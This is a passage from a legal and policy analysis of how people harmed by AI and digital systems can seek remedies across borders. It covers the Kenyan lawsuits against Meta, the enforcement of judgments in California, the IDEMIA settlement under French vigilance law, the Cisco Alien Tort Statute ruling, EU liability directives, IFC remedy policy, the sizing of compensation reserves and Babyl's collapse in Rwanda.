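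| Date | Case | Ruling on Meta's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Motaung | Meta stays in the case, but Motaung needs permission to serve papers abroad |
| 20 April 2023 | dismissed moderators | objection rejected |
| 23 January 2024 | Motaung | permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland |
| 20 September 2024 | both moderators' cases | appeals rejected, with Meta's presence in Kenya left for trial |
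| 3 April 2025 | Ethiopian claim | claim goes ahead before at least three judges |

Motaung needed 20 months to get permission to deliver his papers properly. After the April 2025 ruling, Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. The Ethiopian case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, almost four years after Meareg filed it. The hearing was on whether the claimants could add new evidence, and the court does not appear to have ruled on that by early December.

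Meta has therefore lost on jurisdiction so far, but it has not had to defend its algorithm at trial. At a trial, the claimants would have to show that the algorithm contributed to the killing, which would be difficult because the killers might have seen the posts without any recommendation or already known the professor. Leaked company documents may help the claimants. Gathimba, who is critical of Meta, cites one as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its user engagement metrics.

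### Collecting the money

If the Kenyan judges awarded Meareg $10 million, a Kenyan court could enforce the award only against property in Kenya, where Meta says it has no equipment or staff. The court could order Kenyan companies that owe Meta for advertising to pay him instead. This might recover some money, but advertisers who pay by card usually owe little at any one time.

Meta might also pay voluntarily to stay in the market, and a recent Nigerian case may offer some evidence of whether it would. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Lagos judge ruled in September 2026 that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify profiling them for advertising. The judge gave the company eight weeks to comply, and it is unclear whether it has. Even if Meta has paid, $100,000 is a trivial sum for it, so the payment would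 be weak evidence that it would pay $2.4 billion.

Otherwise Meareg would have to take the judgment to a country where Meta has assets. The United States has no treaty with Kenya on this and no general federal law, so the rules come mostly from the states. California, where Meta has its headquarters, has adopted a model law on foreign money judgments, which works as follows:

1. The judgment must be final and must award a sum of money. The law does not cover an order to change an algorithm.
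2. Meareg files a case in California. He does not have to prove again that Meta harmed him.
3. Meta can object, for instance because Kenya's courts are unfair, because it did not get notice in time, because Meareg won by fraud or because the judgment offends American public policy. It can also argue that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction.
4. If the objections fail, the judgment has the same force as a Californian one, and Meareg can collect from Meta's bank accounts.

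Meta could therefore raise its jurisdiction argument again at the third step, even if it had lost in Kenya. The Californian court would ask whether Meta's link to Kenya met California's standards. A business office in Kenya would be enough if the claim arose from work done through it, but the Nairobi centre belonged to a contractor. If Meta had no office there, Meareg would have to argue that Meta deliberately served the Kenyan market and that his claim relates to that business. That argument is plausible for the moderation in Nairobi but weaker for an algorithm that Meta designed in California.

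The larger obstacle is probably public policy. The American constitution protects much speech that other countries prohibit, and a federal law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. A federal judge in California declared the order unenforceable in 2001 because it conflicted with American protections for free speech. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2006 for other reasons, without settling the question. Meta would surely make the same free speech argument against a judgment about the posts in Ethiopia.

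The moderators would not face that obstacle, because their claims are about pay, dismissal and injury at work. An American court would probably treat an award to them as ordinary compensation, although Meta could still dispute jurisdiction. The family in Kano might be in an even better position, because they would be claiming for a death and the company had deliberately supplied its assistant to Nigerian clinics. Their main worry might be that the company, being small, could not pay.

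The moderators have also sued Meta's Irish company, but Irish courts may not enforce a Kenyan judgment against it. Irish and English courts traditionally enforce a judgment from outside Europe only if the company was present in the foreign country or accepted the court's authority. In 1990, English judges applied that rule to Cape Industries, an English mining company that a Texas court had ordered to pay damages to workers made ill by asbestos. They refused to enforce the judgment because they found that Cape had not been present in the United States. A company that operates online in Kenya without registering there could rely on the same rule against Kenyan workers.

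The pursuit of a foreign company's assets can last for years, as a case from Ecuador shows. In 2011 a court there ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay billions of dollars for pollution in the Amazon, and Ecuador's highest court later set the amount at about $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost nothing left in the country. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2014 that the claimants' American lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud, and he barred them from collecting it in the United States. Attempts to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina also failed. The fraud finding makes the case unusual, but even with an honest judgment the claimants would have had to look for property in one country after another.

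### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 could spare claimants some of this trouble, because it obliges its members to recognise one another's civil judgments that meet certain conditions. It took effect between the European Union and Ukraine in 2023, and the United Kingdom joined in 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, so it does not help claimants enforce a Kenyan judgment in California.

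Even if both countries joined, the treaty would not cover many claims about AI. It excludes defamation and privacy, because states disagree about how to balance them against free speech. A judgment like the Lagos one on profiling would probably fall outside it, and so would an award to Tekle if a court treated the false accusations against him as defamation. The treaty also excludes regulators' fines, because it covers only civil and commercial matters.

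A judgment for death or physical injury can qualify if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court. Meareg would have trouble meeting this condition because the gunmen acted in Ethiopia. The moderators' psychological injuries would probably not count as physical ones, so their judgments would have to qualify in some other way. In the triage case, the family would argue that the act was the bad advice, which appeared on a screen in Kano, and the company would reply that it was a mistake in training the model, which happened in California.

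A company can also accept a court's authority in advance, which is normally enough under both the treaty and Californian law. The Dutch foundation could make its grant conditional on the company agreeing that patients may sue it in Nigeria. This would remove the dispute over jurisdiction both in the Nigerian court and in the court asked to enforce the judgment, although the company might ask for a larger grant to cover the risk.

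### Terms of service that choose the court

Many companies use their contracts to choose where people can sue them. Facebook's terms, as Meta described them to the Kenyan court, require disputes to be heard in a federal court in northern California or a state court in San Mateo County. Justice Mugambi held that a contract did not prevent him from hearing a claim about fundamental rights, but he did not rule separately on the clause. Meta could raise it again at trial. It could also raise it in California against recognition of a Kenyan judgment, because a court there can refuse to recognise a judgment if the parties had agreed to go to a different court.

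Courts in the English tradition usually enforce clauses that choose where disputes will be heard, unless there is a strong reason not to. That makes sense when two companies have negotiated a contract, but Facebook's users can't negotiate its terms. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to enforce a Facebook clause that would have required a woman to bring her privacy case in California. The majority relied on the unequal bargaining power and the importance of privacy rights.

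Other companies require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in most countries have to respect arbitration agreements and enforce arbitrators' awards. They can refuse if the agreement is invalid. Uber's contract with its Canadian drivers required arbitration in the Netherlands at an initial cost of about 14,500 US dollars, which was most of a driver's annual income from the work. Canada's Supreme Court ruled the clause invalid in 2020.

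Neither kind of clause normally binds people who never agreed to it. The claim over Professor Meareg's death did not arise from his own use of Facebook, and the child in Kano never accepted the triage company's terms, though the clinic probably did. If the family sued the clinic and won, the clinic might have to go to California, or pay for arbitration, to recover the money from the company that made the mistake. If it couldn't afford that, it would bear the whole loss.

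### Should one country's court judge a global algorithm?

Meta's objections have a serious argument behind them, even if they can sound like excuses for delay. Facebook operates in most countries, and if the courts in each can judge how it ranks posts, their orders may contradict one another. A Kenyan court might order Meta to demote posts accusing an ethnic group of treason, while an Ethiopian court orders it to promote the government's warnings about traitors. Meta could not obey both orders for users in Ethiopia.

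The rule that helps Meareg could also be abused. If Kenyan courts can judge posts about Ethiopia because moderators worked in Nairobi, an authoritarian state that hosts a moderation centre could punish posts about its neighbours. Liability would also be hard to predict, because a company would not know which country's law applied to a post until someone sued. It might respond by removing lawful speech or by keeping its staff out of countries where their presence could expose it to lawsuits. Kenya wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that this has led its government, in effect, to side with Meta.

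Contradictory orders are a danger mainly when courts rule on what a platform must show. An order to pay compensation to one family does not stop Meta from obeying any other court. A court can also limit its orders to users in its own country. Meta can evidently vary its product by country. The Guardian's *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 18 billion dollars to settle a case brought by 29 American states and to change certain features in the United States. An order limited to Kenyan users would be less useful to Meareg, because most of the people who saw the posts about his father were presumably in Ethiopia.

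Meta could have predicted that Kenyan law would apply to its moderation of Ethiopian posts, because it chose to do that work from Nairobi. It also had warning of the danger, since nearly a year before the war a United Nations expert on free expression urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts. It is harder to predict how much an algorithm has to amplify a post before the company that owns the algorithm is liable. No Kenyan court has answered that, and none can until a case gets past the dispute over jurisdiction.

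The objection is much weaker for the triage company. It has to satisfy the medical standards of the countries where clinics use its assistant, as drug and medical device makers already do. If two countries set different standards, the company could meet the stricter one everywhere or stop supplying one of the countries. A Nigerian judgment that it should have tested the model on Nigerian patients would not conflict with any order a Californian court is likely to make.

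## Suing a developer in its own country

A family in Kano could sue the triage company in California, where it has its headquarters. American courts can hear almost any claim against a company in its home state, so the family would not have to prove that the company did business in Nigeria. A similar question has taken up years of the Kenyan cases against Meta. If the family won, the court could have the company's bank accounts seized. The company also has no immunity like the one that ended the Indian residents' suit against the IFC in Washington.

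The company's documents are in California too. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's internal records and question its employees under oath. The family could learn whether the company had tested the assistant on Nigerian patients, or whether an engineer had warned that it missed malaria. French and German courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files. A family that prefers to sue in Nigeria can still ask an American judge for evidence, because a federal statute allows judges, but does not require them, to order companies in their district to provide evidence for a case abroad.

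The main disadvantages are distance and cost. Californian lawyers often work for a share of the award, but they may turn down a case if the likely award is small and the witnesses are in another country.

### What claimants have to show

Even in its home court, a company can argue that a foreign court is better placed to hear the case. Shiley, a Californian company, made artificial heart valves, and the families of Norwegian and Swedish patients who had died sued it in California. In 1991 the state's Supreme Court upheld a decision to pause the cases so that Scandinavian courts could hear them. Shiley had promised to accept those courts' authority, provide its American documents and pay any final judgment.

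The triage case is similar, so a judge might well send the family's case to Nigeria. On Shiley's terms, that would be a good result, because the family would get a trial near home, the company's records and a promise to pay, none of which Abrham Meareg has in Kenya. By contrast, since 2005 EU law has required courts in the European Union to hear claims against a company based in their country, even if a court outside the EU would be more convenient.

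The family also needs a law that entitles it to compensation. The judge decides which country's law applies, often that of the place where the harm happened. A typical negligence claim would require the family to show that the company owed patients a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the boy would probably have lived if it had not. Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove. The claim fails if the nurse would have sent the boy home anyway, and the best evidence of this is in the clinic's records. California generally allows two years after a death to sue, but a family could easily take longer than that to learn that software was involved.

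### The French case against IDEMIA

In France, claimants can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. A 2017 law imposes a "duty of vigilance" on French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish a plan that identifies serious risks to people and the environment from their own activities and those of their subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers, and they must act on it. If a plan is inadequate, the law works as follows:

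1. Someone with a legitimate interest, such as a human rights group, sends the company a formal notice.
2. The company has three months to comply.
3. The claimant can then ask a court in Paris to order the company to comply, with a penalty for each day of delay.
4. People who have already suffered harm can claim damages, but only for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

IDEMIA is a French company that sells fingerprint, iris and face recognition systems to governments. In 2018 it agreed to supply equipment for Kenya's digital identity system, Huduma Namba, which was to give people a number they would need for public services. Kenya's Nubian minority has long had trouble getting identity papers, and campaigners feared the system would exclude such groups further. In 2020 a Kenyan court told the government to create a sound legal framework before using the system, and in October 2021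 the High Court ruled the rollout unlawful because nobody had assessed the data protection risks.

Those rulings bound the Kenyan government but not its supplier. *In the Eyes of IDEMIA's Vigilance Plan 2023*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, notes that Kenyan lawsuits over digital projects rarely include the foreign companies that developed the technology.

Two Kenyan organisations, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Nubian Rights Forum, therefore joined with Data Rights, a French one. They sent IDEMIA formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022 and sued in Paris in July 2022. They argued that IDEMIA had sold the equipment without checking whether Kenya might use it to exclude minorities or spy on people. The Kenya Human Rights Commission says they asked the court to order a proper assessment of the risks of IDEMIA's products and safeguards against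 those risks. The case went to mediation. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID system's human rights risks* (2023) announced a settlement on 1 August.

**What IDEMIA changed.** In its plan for 2021, IDEMIA (2021) did mention that customers might misuse its products, but only in a short section that relied on its existing export checks. IDEMIA's *Vigilance Plan* (2023), which covers 2022, has much more:

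- a map of the human rights risks of its products, which the company drew up for the first time in 2022;
- a Human Rights Committee of four senior managers, which reviews sensitive deals, including some sales to governments that score poorly on a published democracy index;
- advice to governments to investigate before rejecting someone as a duplicate, to offer another way to prove identity, and not to make digital ID the only route to basic services.

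The advice on other ways to prove identity matters because even rare errors affect many people. IDEMIA says its fingerprint error rate is below 0.5 percent. If 20 million adults each tried once, a system with a 0.5 percent error rate would turn away 100,000 of them.

According to IDEMIA's *2023 Vigilance Plan* (2024), the company now tries to include a clause in its contracts asking customers to make human rights commitments. It also structures its offers so that it can add controls and blocks if the committee requires them. Of the 29 projects it reviewed in 2023, it approved 11, attached conditions to 9 and rejected 9.

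The lawsuit probably does not explain all of this. IDEMIA set up its first review procedure, for a single product, in February 2022, after the first notice but five months before the suit. It extended the procedure to several products that November, after the claimants had sued.

The Nubian Rights Forum's director said that IDEMIA had accepted several, but not all, of the claimants' comments on safeguards. A legal officer at the Kenya Human Rights Commission called the agreement "still far from what we hoped for". According to Data Rights, the two sides did not agree on key provisions about the risk that digital ID systems exclude people.

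The plan does contain advice on exclusion, but IDEMIA promises only to recommend a fallback to governments. It does not promise to refuse a sale if a government won't provide one. CIPIT similarly criticises the 2023 plan for not explaining how IDEMIA will ensure that its business partners apply the safeguards. IDEMIA says that bodies such as the World Bank often support or finance its identity projects, and a lender could fill part of this gap by making the fallback a condition of its loan.

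The settlement also left open whether the French law covers a customer's misuse of a product. The law mentions subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but not customers, so the claimants would have had to persuade the court that selling the equipment was IDEMIA's own activity and that the risk of misuse by Kenya resulted from it. The announced settlement included no payment to Kenyans. Kenya's government has since replaced Huduma Namba with a new digital ID, Maisha Namba.

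### Cisco and the persecution of Falun Gong

China banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. In 2011 a group of members sued the American network equipment maker Cisco in California. They alleged that Cisco's engineers in the United States had helped to create Golden Shield, a surveillance system that identified Falun Gong members from their internet activity, and had later added video surveillance with facial recognition. They said officials then arrested and tortured people the system had identified.

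Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief on the claimants' side, quotes their account of how the data was used. They say that officials torturing one man brought up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously (Scheffer (2026), *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*).

When the claimants sued, Cisco called the allegations baseless and said that it sold the same equipment in China as elsewhere and did not customise its products to help repression. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group that welcomed the ruling, adds that US Commerce Department rules permitted the sales. No court has decided who is right, because the case never reached trial. At the stage it reached, judges assume the allegations are true and ask only whether the law would then provide a remedy.

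The claimants relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong that violates international law but does not specify who has a right to sue. In *Sosa* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise new rights to sue if the international rule was clear and widely accepted, and if it was prudent for a court to act without Congress. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that in 2013 the court excluded claims with too little connection to the United States, and in 2018 it excluded claims against foreign companies. In 2021 the court held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough of a connection.

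The Cisco claimants could point to design work in San Jose, and a federal appeals court revived their case in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against them by 6 to 3. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international norms. She gave two main reasons:

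- The power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. Since 2004 the court has held that a single sound reason to leave the matter to Congress is enough to stop a judge from acting.
- Cases under the statute nearly always affect foreign policy. Even a suit against an American company usually requires a judge to examine terrible acts by a foreign government.

Barrett left in place only claims for the three offences that lawyers associated with international law in 1789: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct. One claimant, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. That law allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, and eight of the nine justices agreed that it does not cover people who only help the torturer.

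Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She thought judges should weigh the foreign policy risks case by case. She thought they looked small here because Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution, and because China had not objected to this suit, though it had objected to an earlier one. She also denied that courts faced a large number of claims. A study counted only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

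Her argument about foreign policy is convincing for this case, but it does not fully answer Barrett's other point, about who should decide whether such a right exists. Barrett's opinion leaves Congress free to create one. But victims of foreign surveillance have few votes in American elections, so they may wait a long time.

### Claims that remain against American developers

Almost every claim against a company under the Alien Tort Statute alleged that it had helped someone else commit the abuse, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). The Supreme Court's ruling has ended those claims, and it may also affect claimants who have already won. CACI (2026), a military contractor, is citing the ruling to ask an appeals court to throw out a judgment in favour of former detainees in Iraq. White & Case expects that companies may also pay less in settlements,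 which had been worth millions of dollars in some cases.

Scheffer argues that the ruling clears the way for American companies to help repressive governments, though he notes that claims in state and foreign courts remain possible. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) expects future human rights cases in American courts to rely on specific statutes or on foreign law. The options now include:

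- **State law.** People can sue for negligence, wrongful death or a defective product without proving a violation of international law. This is the natural route for the family in Kano, who lose nothing because of the Cisco ruling. California also allows claims against those who knowingly help someone commit an assault, so a surveillance victim could try that. The company would reply that foreign policy is a federal matter, and that the claim came too late.
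- **Foreign law.** An American court can apply another country's law. This would suit a Nigerian patient better than a Falun Gong member, since China itself banned the movement.
- **Federal statutes that expressly allow a suit.** The law on human trafficking covers forced labour, and the torture statute still applies to individuals who subject someone to torture. Neither fits a company that sells surveillance software.

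### The EU's due diligence directive

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive to extend duties like the French ones to very large companies in every member state. It cut the directive back in early 2026, before any company had to comply. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Their duties begin in July 2029.

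IDEMIA would qualify on recent figures. It had 15,000 employees in 2022, and its *Corporate Social Responsibility Report 2024* (2025) gives revenue of €2.8 billion. Meta would qualify too, but Clearview and the triage company are far too small. The size test is a poor guide to risk in AI because a company with a few dozen employees can supply a system that affects millions of people.

The 2024 version would also have let victims claim damages in every member state if a company broke its due diligence duties and harmed them. Courts would have had to apply that right even if a foreign law would normally govern the claim. The 2026 changes removed both rules. Civil liability now depends on each country's own law, although a company found liable must still pay full compensation. A French or German court will often judge a Kenyan's claim under Kenyan law, which may not contain a due diligence duty.

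Public authorities can still investigate companies and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A Kenyan organisation could send the authorities evidence without suing, but any fine would go to the state.

The directive appears not to cover a foreign government's use of a product. It covers a company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of business partners that supply the company or that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. A government that buys and runs an ID system is a customer rather than one of these partners. The directive also excludes the distribution of surveillance equipment and other export-controlled products once a state has authorised the export.

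Claimants could argue that designing a product without safeguards is part of the company's own operations. That argument is reasonable if the design itself does harm, for instance if a fingerprint reader fails for manual labourers, but weaker if the product works as intended and a government uses it to find dissidents. IDEMIA's revised plan therefore goes further on misuse than the directive seems to require. France must adapt its law to the directive by July 2028, and it is unclear how much of the present law will survive.

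### The EU's new product liability rules

A second directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

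These rules would suit the triage case very well. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They do not cover discrimination or a lost benefit, so they would not help people like Fatima in Jordan or Mirjana in Serbia even if their countries were in the EU.

The directive does not limit compensation to EU residents. The obstacle for a person harmed outside the EU is an older regulation that determines which country's law a court applies. For defective products, this is usually the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. If a Dutch company had built the triage assistant instead of a Californian one, a Dutch court would have to hear the Kano family's claim, but it would apply Nigerian law.

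The regulation makes an exception if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that the product would be marketed in that country. The Dutch company could hardly claim this, because the foundation paid it to supply Nigerian clinics. After the death, the two sides could also agree to use Dutch law, but the company would have little reason to agree.

The family would still have a claim under Nigeria's 2018 consumer protection act, which makes suppliers liable for damage from defective goods and services. Dutch rules on obtaining documents would apply because the trial would be in the Netherlands. But the family would probably not benefit from the European presumptions, which would help most if the model were complicated. People who live in the EU gain most from the new directive. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew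 it in 2025.

### The arguments for and against home courts

Supporters of suing a developer in its own country argue that only its own courts can force it to comply. This is mostly true of orders to correct a model, because California's law on foreign judgments does not cover them. Even so, a company that wants to keep a market may obey a foreign order, as Worldcoin did in Kenya. The argument is weaker for compensation, which the California law does cover.

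The case for suing a developer in its own country is strongest when the local state is the abuser. The Falun Gong claimants could not expect a Chinese court to hear them, and the American ruling left them without an obvious alternative. But even a court with full power over a developer can only enforce the duties the law imposes. The Paris court could have imposed daily penalties on IDEMIA only to make it write and follow a better plan.

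A court in the developer's home country may decide an injury claim under the law of the place where the harm happened, so critics are often wrong to object that home courts export their own country's law for these claims. In 2021 a Dutch appeals court applied Nigerian law when it held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for oil spills in the Niger Delta.

The objection is stronger against the French vigilance law, because France created the duty to plan. But the duty binds only the French company, and Kenya can still buy from someone else. In IDEMIA's case, the duty also supported what Kenyan judges had already demanded of their own government. The Cisco case was more delicate because an American court would have had to decide whether Chinese officials had committed torture.

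The critics also fear that companies will stop selling to poorer countries. This fear has some support, because IDEMIA rejected nearly a third of the projects it reviewed in 2023. Its review concentrates on sanctioned countries and governments with low democracy scores, and many of those countries are poor. The company doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal protected people from repression or deprived them of a useful service, or whether a less careful supplier took the contract. The other 20 projects went ahead, 9 with conditions, so IDEMIA did not withdraw from these markets.

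For a product like the triage assistant, the effect on sales would depend largely on the size of the awards. Suppose that in one year it handles 200,000 consultations and the company is liable for five deaths. If courts award $20,000 for each death, the cost is $100,000, or 50 cents per consultation. If they award $2 million for each, the cost is $50 per consultation, and the foundation would probably have to end the programme.

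A California court that applied Nigerian law, including Nigerian levels of compensation, would therefore meet much of this objection. But a family in Kano might then receive a small fraction of what a family in California would get for the same mistake. Even the lower awards would give the company a reason to find its errors. If testing the model on Nigerian patients' records cost $60,000 and reduced the deaths from five to one, the company would save $80,000 in awards in the first year.

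## Who repairs the system and who compensates

Even if a court orders the triage company to pay the family in Kano, the assistant can keep giving the same advice for other children. A full remedy may require someone to stop the harm, correct the system, restore what people lost, and pay compensation for what can't be restored. The party with the power to do one of these often lacks the money or has no reason to spend it.

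| Repair | Who has the power | Who has the money |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the harm | the deployer, by switching the system off, or the developer, if it runs on the developer's servers | stopping costs little, but a replacement service may cost the deployer or funder a lot |
| Correcting the system | the developer for a faulty model, the deployer for wrong data | the developer, or the funder if the developer earns nothing from the system |
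| Restoring what people lost | the deployer, by reopening decisions and paying arrears | the deployer's government |
| Paying compensation | a court, an insurer or anyone who agrees to pay | the developer, its insurer or the funder |

One kind of repair does not guarantee the others. Worldcoin deleted its Kenyan iris data, apparently without compensating anyone, and the World Bank's training and workshops in Serbia restored no benefits.

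Arrears are often easier to fund than they seem. If a ministry wrongly removes people from a programme like Serbia's, it keeps the money it would have paid them, so it could afford to pay them back. But in a programme like Jordan's, which has a fixed number of places, that money has already gone to other households, and the arrears have to come from other funds.

### What the IFC will pay for

A funder could cover such costs, but the most developed policy on the subject commits the lender to very little. That policy, IFC/MIGA (2025), is shared by the World Bank Group's private-sector and insurance arms and deals with harm from projects they support. Their boards approved it on 3 April 2025 for a three-year trial. According to the IFC, no other development lender had set out such a framework. Accountability Counsel's *Statement by Civil Society and Community Organizations* (2025) welcomed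 it as the Group's first policy on remedy.

Under the policy, the client, usually the company that received the investment, must pay to repair any harm. The IFC can press the client to do so, and it may pay for "enabling activities". These include hiring independent experts to establish the facts, training the client or the community, and funding local projects such as a job training centre. The IFC's contribution is voluntary, and managers decide on it case by case. The money can come from the project's own funding, donor trust funds or the IFC's budget.

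If the IFC had invested in the triage company, then after the death in Kano it might pay for an independent test of the model or for training the nurses. It would expect the company to compensate the family, and would not have to do so itself if the company refused.

The policy does not rule out direct compensation, but it warns that clients might take less care if they expected the lender to pay. It also warns that the IFC could face more lawsuits and become reluctant to invest in risky countries. The worry about clients is reasonable. But much of the IFC's concern is about unlimited liability, which it could avoid by agreeing to a fixed sum for each project in advance.

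A lender also loses influence when it leaves a project. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) reports that people affected by coal plants in the Philippines are still seeking remedy after the IFC sold its last shares in the bank that financed the plants. People harmed by projects on the public side of the World Bank can also go without remedy, even when its complaints office finds fault. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* describes a road project in Bolivia where the Inspection Panel found that management had caused harm by breaching its own policies, and where communities say they have still received no redress.

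### Duties that come from a contract

A contract can impose duties that no regulator does. The IFC's clients already have to meet its environmental and social standards and run a channel for complaints. A funder could add terms that suit software. In the triage case, the grant agreement between the Dutch foundation and the Californian company might contain the following:

- The company reports every death or serious injury within ten days.
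- An independent auditor may test the model on Nigerian patients' records at any time and publish the results.
- The company keeps its logs and every version of the model for six years, since claims may come late.
- The company corrects a dangerous error within 14 days, or switches off the part of the assistant that causes it.
- Part of the grant goes into a reserve, which an independent trustee uses to pay people the assistant has harmed.
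- The foundation gives six months' notice before it stops paying, and the clinics receive their records and a working copy of the software.

Public bodies can start from the updated European model clauses for buying AI, published in 2025, which require the supplier to keep logs, accept audits and correct a system that falls short of the agreed requirements. The clauses deliberately leave out payment, liability and the choice of law. A ministry that copies them covers most of the list above but still has to write its own terms on compensation.

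These terms are only useful if someone enforces them. The foundation can enforce them most easily while it still owes the company money, so it should hold back part of the grant until the company has met its duties. The World Bank no longer had this leverage over Serbia once it had paid out its loan.

Patients have a harder time enforcing the agreement because they did not sign it. Under the traditional rule in English law, which Nigerian courts largely still follow, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. England changed this rule by statute in 1999, and an outsider can now enforce a term if the contract allows it or if the term is meant to benefit people like her. Dutch and Californian law also let outsiders enforce some promises made for their benefit. The Gujarat residents' similar claim against the IFC failed because the IFC had immunity, which a foundation or software company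 does not have.

The foundation could settle the matter with one sentence in the agreement that chooses Dutch law and lets the clinics' patients enforce the duties to correct errors and to pay from the reserve. Many commercial contracts instead bar outsiders from enforcing any of their terms. A company might accept the patients' right more readily if the agreement capped its liability to them at the amount in the reserve.

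### How large a reserve should be

Suppose 100,000 households apply for a benefit of 60 dollars a month, and a faulty formula wrongly refuses 2 percent of them. The exclusion error is higher than 2 percent because it is a share of eligible households only. The agency takes 8 months to find and correct the fault.

- Households wrongly refused: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000
- Payments lost each month: 2,000 × 60 = 120,000 dollars
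- Payments lost in 8 months: 120,000 × 8 = 960,000 dollars

A reserve of 960,000 dollars would therefore cover the arrears. A reserve of 360,000 dollars would be enough if the agency corrected the fault in three months, and 120,000 if it did so in one.

Much of the delay usually comes before anyone knows there is a fault, so looking for errors can save more than faster programming. If the agency refused 70,000 households altogether, about 1 refusal in 35 was wrong. If inspectors visit 100 refused households at random, they have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that should have been paid. At 50 dollars a visit, this costs 5,000 dollars, little more than the arrears that build up in a day. Finding one wrong refusal gives the staff a case to trace, though it does not prove that the formula is at fault.

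Nobody knows the error rate before the system starts. If it turns out to be 4 percent, the arrears double. A funder could base the reserve on a cautious guess and adjust it after the first round of visits. The agency would also have to identify all 2,000 households. This is easy if the formula misread data the agency already holds, because the agency can run the corrected formula on the old applications. If the data themselves were wrong, as with Serbia's scrapped cars, somebody has to ask the households.

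Paying arrears does not make up for all the harm. A family that went without 60 dollars a month may have borrowed at high interest, sold a goat or taken a child out of school. The reserve could add a fixed supplement for this, say 20 percent, which would bring the total for 8 months to 1,152,000 dollars.

If the developer or the ministry gets back any leftover money, it has a reason to reject claims and to avoid looking for errors. This is a good argument for having an independent trustee and for spending the remainder on the benefit programme.

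### Babylon's collapse and its Rwandan patients

Most of these duties depend on the developer staying in business. Babylon Health, a British company that sold medical consultations by phone, went bankrupt in 2023. Its Rwandan service, Babyl, used AI software to help triage patients, much as the invented assistant does. In March 2020 the company signed a ten-year partnership with the Rwandan government. Babyl reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities, according to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), a study based on interviews and group discussions with 192 people.

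Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda* reports that by the end of 2022 Babyl had 2.8 million users, about a fifth of Rwanda's population, and the Gates Foundation had put in 2.2 million dollars. That was very small compared with the 221 million dollars Babylon lost that year. Babylon depended on its American business, and in August 2023 an insurer that provided nearly half of its revenue dropped its contracts, according to Healthcare Dive. A rescue deal collapsed at about the same time.

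On 7 August Babylon told its staff by email that it would wind down Babyl while looking for a new owner. Two days later, two of Babylon's American companies filed for liquidation. In The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023), published on 21 August, Babyl's managing director nevertheless said that operations were continuing without interruption. A former employee told allAfrica that operations stopped around 7 September. Rwanda's health ministry advised patients to go to the nearest health facility. In Britain, by contrast, another company bought Babylon's business and kept treating its patients.

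University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) says that about 2.8 million people had their health care disrupted overnight. That probably overstates the harm, because only about half of the first 2 million people who registered with Babyl had used it by August 2020, and the clinics stayed open. But Babyl was handling about 4,000 consultations a day, and those patients, many in remote areas, had to travel and queue again.

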